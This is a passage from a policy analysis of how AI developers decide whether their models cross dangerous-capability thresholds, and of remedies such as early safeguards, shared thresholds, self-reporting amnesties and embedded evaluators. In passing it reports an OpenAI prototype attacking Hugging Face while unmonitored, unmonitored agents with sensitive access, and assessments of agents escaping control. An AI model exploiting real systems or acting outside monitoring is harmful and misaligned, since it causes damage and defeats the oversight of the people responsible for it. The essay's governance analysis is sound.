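That objection applies only to the condition about exploits. The condition about attacks has no severity requirement, and OpenAI (2026) itself wrote that the incident showed models could exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". The specialists' case is therefore stronger on attacks. Critics could still dispute whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target, and whether the prototype could have succeeded alone, since OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models.

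OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models met the Critical standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a thorough review with outside advisers, followed by a technical report. On 28 July, OpenAI added that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which was for internal research and had never been intended for release. It said its safety bodies would consider the matter under the Preparedness Framework after the review.

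On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. Fortune (2026) described Astra more narrowly, as the first Critical model that OpenAI planned to release, which could be true even if the prototype was Critical too. OpenAI's own wording implies that it had not designated the prototype Critical, but doesn't show whether the company had found the prototype below the threshold or made no finding.

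It is hard to see how OpenAI could have confidently placed the prototype below Critical after the attack if it had applied the "cannot rule out" standard it used for Astra. OpenAI had already underestimated the prototype once. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was why monitoring was not running on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Such an underestimate could come from pressure to save money or from an honest mistake about a new model.

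Further safeguards for a model that was already shut down would have cost OpenAI almost nothing. The legal risk was greater, because declaring the prototype Critical after the attack would have come close to admitting that OpenAI had run a Critical model without the protections its framework requires during development. The California Attorney General's Office, which later accused the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, could have used such an admission. OpenAI therefore had a reason not to settle whether the prototype was Critical, though no public evidence shows that this was why it left the question open.

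The wording may also change. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework now that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described the new approach as broader, and two weeks later it designated Astra under the existing definition. An assessor should check whether both conditions survive in later versions.

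Published records may not be enough to resolve the dispute. In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Concessions made despite the cost

Developers have also conceded thresholds when they could have defended the opposite finding, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded even its highest threshold with Astra. These decisions show that the cost of conceding does not always determine a developer's finding.

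The Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent concessions are weaker evidence about close cases in which the safeguards are far from ready, because each developer had already incurred part of the cost when it conceded. Anthropic had prepared much of ASL-3 before it released Opus 4. OpenAI had set out its plans for stronger biology safeguards in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent.

Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI had to stop some of its work on the model. But OpenAI already needed much of the extra security because of the July incident, and people would have been very suspicious of a below-threshold finding only weeks later. None of these concessions required the years-long pause that Karnofsky feared.

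### What record would settle it

Suspicious findings and concessions that hurt the developer are both unrepresentative of a developer's decisions. Critics pick out the findings that look worst, developers publicise their most responsible decisions, and many other findings attract no attention. A developer that conceded half of its close cases and one that conceded a fifth could both point to several concessions.

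A sign of bias is useful only if it appears more often in biased findings than in honest ones:

new odds of bias = old odds × (how often biased findings show the sign ÷ how often honest findings show it)

Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that cost shaped a finding, or odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that the developer replaced an old test with a new one. If developers do this in 60% of cases where cost shaped the finding and 40% of cases where it didn't, the odds rise to 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. If they do it in only 10% of cases where cost didn't shape the finding, the odds rise to 6 to 4, or 60%. Nobody has measured these frequencies, so assessors can reasonably disagree about how much a replaced test should raise their suspicion.

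A better record would show how findings hold up later. Developers could keep a copy of every model and let outsiders test it again a year later with better methods. Some below-threshold findings would turn out to be wrong, but that alone wouldn't prove bias, because honest testers also miss abilities that people discover later. The useful comparison is between thresholds that were expensive to concede and thresholds that were cheap:

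effect of cost = share of "below" findings overturned when conceding was expensive − share overturned when conceding was cheap

If later tests overturned 12 of 40 below-threshold findings where conceding the threshold would have cost the developer a lot, and 4 of 40 where it would have cost little, the difference would be 20 percentage points. With only five findings in each group, a single finding could produce that difference, so several developers would have to pool their records over several years. The capabilities compared would also have to be about equally hard to test. Otherwise, the difference could reflect the difficulty of testing biology rather than the effect of cost.

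The record would need to include models that were never released and cases where the developer made no finding. For each case, it should contain the cost forecasts managers had seen and a list, written before testing, of the results that would lead to a concession. It could also include judgments from people who didn't know which answer would cost the developer more. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and having separate assessors judge each one. Someone who judges only whether a model helps people acquire a virus would find it hard to steer the overall result.

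The July prototype could be an early entry. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed to assess how the models behaved during the incident, which is a different question from whether the prototype met the definition of Critical. OpenAI said it had encrypted the prototype but did not say it had deleted it. If a copy still exists, outside evaluators could test it against both conditions.

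## Making an honest concession cheaper

A developer has little reason to avoid conceding a threshold if it would lose little by doing so. Most proposed remedies try to reduce that loss, in different ways. The table applies them to the hypothetical developer whose concession cost $0.93 billion.

| Remedy | Cost it reduces | Most it could save in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Building safeguards before a model needs them | Delay | $0.26 billion |
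| Applying the same rules to rivals | Customers lost to rivals | $0.48 billion |
| Reporting risk without fixed consequences | Everything that follows automatically from the finding | $0.93 billion |
| Smaller penalties for developers that report themselves | Fines | Nothing, because the estimate leaves out fines |
| Outside evaluators | None; they weaken the developer's control over the finding | Nothing |

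Early building and equal rules together would cut the cost to $0.19 billion.

### Safeguards that are ready in time

Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it first used them. When it released Claude Opus 4, it mostly had to switch on protections it had already built.

The danger of building early is that the model may never reach the threshold. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million, and having them ready would avoid a delay worth $260 million. The developer wastes the $100 million only if it never needs them, so with *p* as the chance that it will, building early pays when:

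260*p* > 100(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above about 28%

Staff also need a reason to start building safeguards. Anthropic says its old policy gave them one, because everyone knew that a model could not launch without its safeguards. Its new policy has fewer fixed requirements and relies partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets public goals and grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two goals by launching some security research projects and finishing an internal report. Neither shows that the roadmap can get staff to build an expensive safeguard.

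Replacing one large threshold with several smaller ones can remove a developer's incentive to deny that its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose crossing a threshold requires $400 million of safeguards, and the developer expects a false finding that its model is below the threshold to cost $150 million on average, allowing for the chance of getting caught. The false finding saves it a net $250 million. If four thresholds each add $100 million of safeguards instead, and the expected penalty for each false finding stays at $150 million, the developer loses $50 million on each false finding.

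This works only if the penalty doesn't shrink when the steps do. Having four thresholds also means arguing over ambiguous evidence four times, and a new model may cross two thresholds at once, before the safeguards for the higher one exist.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) suggests adding thresholds for AI research that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter safeguards. This was still only a suggestion in the version in force in summer 2026, but the company had already tried something similar. In 2025 it wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) described the report as "not currently load-bearing" because the model had not crossed the threshold that would require one. The company then promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

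In February 2026 Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was below its lower threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It still published the sabotage report that conceding the threshold would have required, so conceding would have added much less work than starting from nothing. Anthropic abolished the threshold two weeks later.

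### Stating a risk without a fixed penalty

Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. According to Anthropic's policy, each report describes what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It also has to discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry. Crossing one doesn't oblige the company to stop or to adopt the recommended safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide what to do.

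A company should find it easier to admit a problem if the admission has no serious consequences. The second report, published in August 2026, fits this expectation. In it, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security professionals. The company also reported an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of the format but changed his mind because the company revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

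The reasoning is less impressive. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first report that covers automated research. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low, partly because of a staff survey in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way. It agreed with the rating only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

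A developer may also be tempted to stay below a threshold even when the consequence of crossing it is light. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

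That is about as close to the threshold as a French firm with 49 employees is to 50. One figure doesn't prove bias, especially since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the public wording was clearly firmer than the private wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

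Anthropic had something to lose by conceding that its model had crossed this threshold. It would have had to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, and two of its promises about matching or waiting for competitors apply only to models this capable. Bad press would probably have hurt the company more than either of these commitments.

The obvious objection is that a finding with no consequence protects nobody, because rating the risk as moderate does not hinder a terrorist who gets help from a model. Under the old policy, a concession at least required Anthropic to act, whereas now it could report a serious risk, explain why it thinks the benefits are greater, and continue.

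I don't think publication alone solves this problem, but someone other than the assessor can impose the consequences. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot fine anyone or change a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can do both, and it reads the safety board's reports. Risk Reports have a weaker version of this arrangement. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text, and the company's board and an oversight trust receive it, but only after the chief executive has approved it.

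Separation is therefore easiest to defend for safeguards that a developer keeps regardless of what it finds, as Anthropic now does with ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. The case for it is weakest when the safeguards don't exist yet and nobody outside the company can demand them.

### The same rules for rivals

A developer loses fewer customers by conceding if its rivals have to concede at the same point, but at present they may not have to. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared three companies' published approaches to cybersecurity thresholds. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect, and Anthropic has none. If all three built the same model, OpenAI might have to concede, Google DeepMind might not, and Anthropic would have no cybersecurity threshold to concede.

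The paper proposes a common minimum together with a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold for itself. For misuse, the common unit is expected harm:

expected harm = attacks attempted per year × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of some kind a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. A new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, which brings the total to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million. The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If restricting it to vetted users cuts exposure to a fifth, the model adds only $40 million. A developer could therefore stay under a shared limit by restricting access, even if the model's abilities didn't change.

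The results differ by threat:

- **Cybersecurity:** a common threshold looks feasible around the level OpenAI calls High. No equivalent of OpenAI's Critical exists at the other two companies.
- **Biology:** the evidence is too thin to support any number.
- **AI research:** a limit based on the pace of progress would already cover the wording that all three companies use.

The numbers in the cybersecurity model are mostly the researchers' illustrative guesses, and small changes in them have large effects. An attack with five stages, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds 33% of the time. A company that measured each stage at 75% would report 24%, more than a quarter less.

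A shared method for measuring the pace of AI research also leaves room for choice. METR compared recent progress at Anthropic with the earlier trend, which is roughly what Anterola and colleagues recommend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, and other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A common threshold of 2 would settle little unless the rules also fixed those choices in advance.

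Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that no body yet exists to enforce a common threshold. A law could create one, and could also bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement because they would welcome a rival's pause. In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic recommended that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei wants the federal law he proposed in November to be a minimum that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

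Legal minimums have familiar weaknesses. Companies may treat the minimum as all they need to do, and the law may not reach developers in other countries. Lawmakers also take years to revise a technical standard, while the leading models change every few months.

Until a law exists, developers could agree on safeguards among themselves, but competition law makes that risky. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two leading developers agreed to hold back their next models for six weeks, a court might treat them as a cartel restricting supply. They could ask the Justice Department whether it would object, but a favourable answer would not stop a customer or a state from suing. Congress could remove the risk with a narrow antitrust exemption.

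The exemption would have to be narrow because companies also collude to keep safeguards weak. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology. A safe exemption would let AI developers agree on minimum safeguards but not maximum ones. Officials could attend the meetings and keep the minutes.

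### Smaller penalties for those who report

Daimler would have owed about €727 million in that case, but it paid nothing because it had told the Commission about the cartel. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explain the logic of such discounts in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the fine for a violation is $100 million and the regulator catches 30% of violators. A company that stays silent expects to pay $30 million, so if the regulator charges companies that report themselves $29 million, reporting is cheaper. A violation still costs almost as much as before, so the discount barely weakens deterrence, and the regulator spends less on investigations.

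An AI developer that reports a false finding faces another cost, because it then has to install the safeguards. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator catches a silent developer, *F* the fine if it does, *C* the cost of the safeguards and *r* the fine for a developer that reports itself. Reporting is cheaper if:

*r* + *C* < *p*(*F* + *C*), or *r* < *pF* − (1 − *p*)*C*

With safeguards that cost $50 million and a 30% chance of getting caught, the results in millions of dollars are:

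| Fine if caught | Expected cost of silence | Highest fine at which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 | None; the regulator would have to pay the developer $34.7 million |
| 100 | 45 | None; the regulator would have to pay the developer $5 million |
| 200 | 75 | 25 |
| 500 | 165 | 115 |

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so even a complete amnesty would not persuade a developer that cared only about money to concede that its model had crossed a threshold. An amnesty becomes useful only once the fine is large compared with the cost of the safeguards.

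The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered this kind of deal since the mid-1990s. Under its Audit Policy, it waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 days. The company still has to give up any significant savings from breaking the rule. The EPA excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and the company has to report the problem before an inspector or a member of the public would have found it.

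Studies of the policy have had mixed results. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies which reported themselves and committed to checking their own compliance later complied better and polluted less. But in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those the agency found itself, and found that the self-reported ones were typically minor. Many were failures to file paperwork. In a paper before their 2011 study, Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement.

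Anthropic's early disclosures were minor. In October 2024 it volunteered that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The classifier gap it disclosed in 2026 was more serious. An amnesty for AI developers would probably bring in many reports of missed deadlines but few admissions that a model had crossed a threshold that is expensive to concede.

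Aviation protects individuals instead of companies. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew descended too early because of unclear approach instructions. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA then set up a confidential reporting system and handed it to NASA in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences.

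NASA removes names from reports before sharing them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident, or the pilot has broken the rules in the past five years. The system has collected well over a million reports. They help identify hazards but are a poor measure of how often those hazards occur, since nobody knows how many pilots don't report.

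A similar scheme could protect a tester who noticed that colleagues had given a model too little time on a hacking test. Anthropic already accepts anonymous reports about breaches of its policy, promises not to retaliate, and updates its board on them every quarter. Its staff still have to trust their employer, much as pilots once had to trust the FAA, so a neutral organisation that collected reports from several developers might be told about more problems. Confidential reports can't replace a concession, though, because customers and governments learn about a dangerous capability only if someone discloses it publicly.

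### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators make a developer's preference for a low finding matter less, though the developer still loses as much by conceding. Most have tested a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timeline supports it.

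Anthropic has gone furthest in opening up to independent evaluators. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The METR team had six people, and Anthropic gave them equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

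METR's work on the pace of research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks. They interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for security staff, that comes to about $260,000. Checking one finding therefore costs far less than the safeguards that might depend on it.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the conclusions but could remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers get METR's verdict and a description of what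 is missing, so they must rely more on METR's reputation than on its evidence.

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became much more honest when plants no longer chose and paid them, which is a reason to look closely at how developers hire evaluators. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use AI, so it may not want to fall out with a leading supplier.

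Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A pooled fund could follow the Gujarat design, with each developer paying in a fixed amount. Anthropic has already given up some control over reviews of its Risk Reports. Since April 2026, its oversight trust has had to approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff.

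None of these evaluators decides whether a developer has crossed a threshold. METR said publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed one, but left the decision to Anthropic. Giving outside evaluators that decision would go much further, and they have biases too. An evaluator that doesn't pay for safeguards but would be blamed for a disaster may judge every doubtful model dangerous, while one that depends on the developer for continued access may judge doubtful models safe.

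The other leading developers have mostly made promises. Early in 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents could escape control inside the companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). On 29 September all four signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Nvidia and SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary in *AISN #83*, and Basu (2026) summed up the day's terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

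The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on these dates with the administration:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

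Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. By 6 December the companies had agreed on when to hire auditors, so there were no audit results to judge. A signer could meet the hiring deadline with an auditor who checks paperwork and never sees a capability test. Anyone relying on such an audit should ask whether the auditor can reject a company's finding that its model is below the threshold, or can only confirm that the company followed its own process.

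### Making false findings more expensive

A regulator can also raise the cost of getting caught instead of lowering the cost of conceding. Up to a point, one can substitute for the other, because the chance of detection at which a false finding stops paying depends on the ratio of the two costs. For the hypothetical developer, this break-even chance was 56% before any fine. Equal rules for rivals would cut the cost of conceding from $0.93 billion to $0.45 billion, and the break-even chance to 27%. Reaching 27% through penalties alone would take an added fine of about $1.8 billion, which exceeds the European maximum of $1.2 billion.

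A big advantage of penalties is that they don't require anyone to weaken a safeguard or reward a company for telling the truth. They work best when facts that emerge later leave little to argue about. If a developer finds its model poor at hacking and customers soon use it to break into well-defended systems, the finding was wrong, and investigators can ask whether staff knew. Penalties also suit deliberate concealment, such as hiding a test result. Partly for this reason, Amodei would keep ordinary liability. In his view, a company that complied with AI regulation should still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

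Penalties for wrong findings work badly when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a developer honestly believes there is a 70% chance that its model is below a biology threshold. If every wrong finding came to light and cost $3.4 billion, a below-threshold finding would cost the developer about $1 billion on average, more than conceding would. It would therefore concede even though its model was probably below the threshold. That might be acceptable for one model, but the developer could instead cancel the laboratory study that could prove it wrong, or make its threshold vaguer.

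A better rule would fine developers for skipping tests, altering scores or failing to pass evidence to the people making the finding. Developers would have to correct honest mistakes but would not be fined for them. A developer that had tested properly and published the results would only have to install the safeguards.

For the most expensive thresholds, no realistic fine is large enough to deter a false finding. The two-year stop for SL5 security, for example, was estimated earlier to cost $3.65 billion. A developer caught making a false finding would still have to stop, so if the chance of detection were 50%, the fine would have to be another $3.65 billion to make honesty the cheaper choice. That is three times the European maximum for the hypothetical company. The case for letting someone else make the finding is strongest when the safeguards cost this much.
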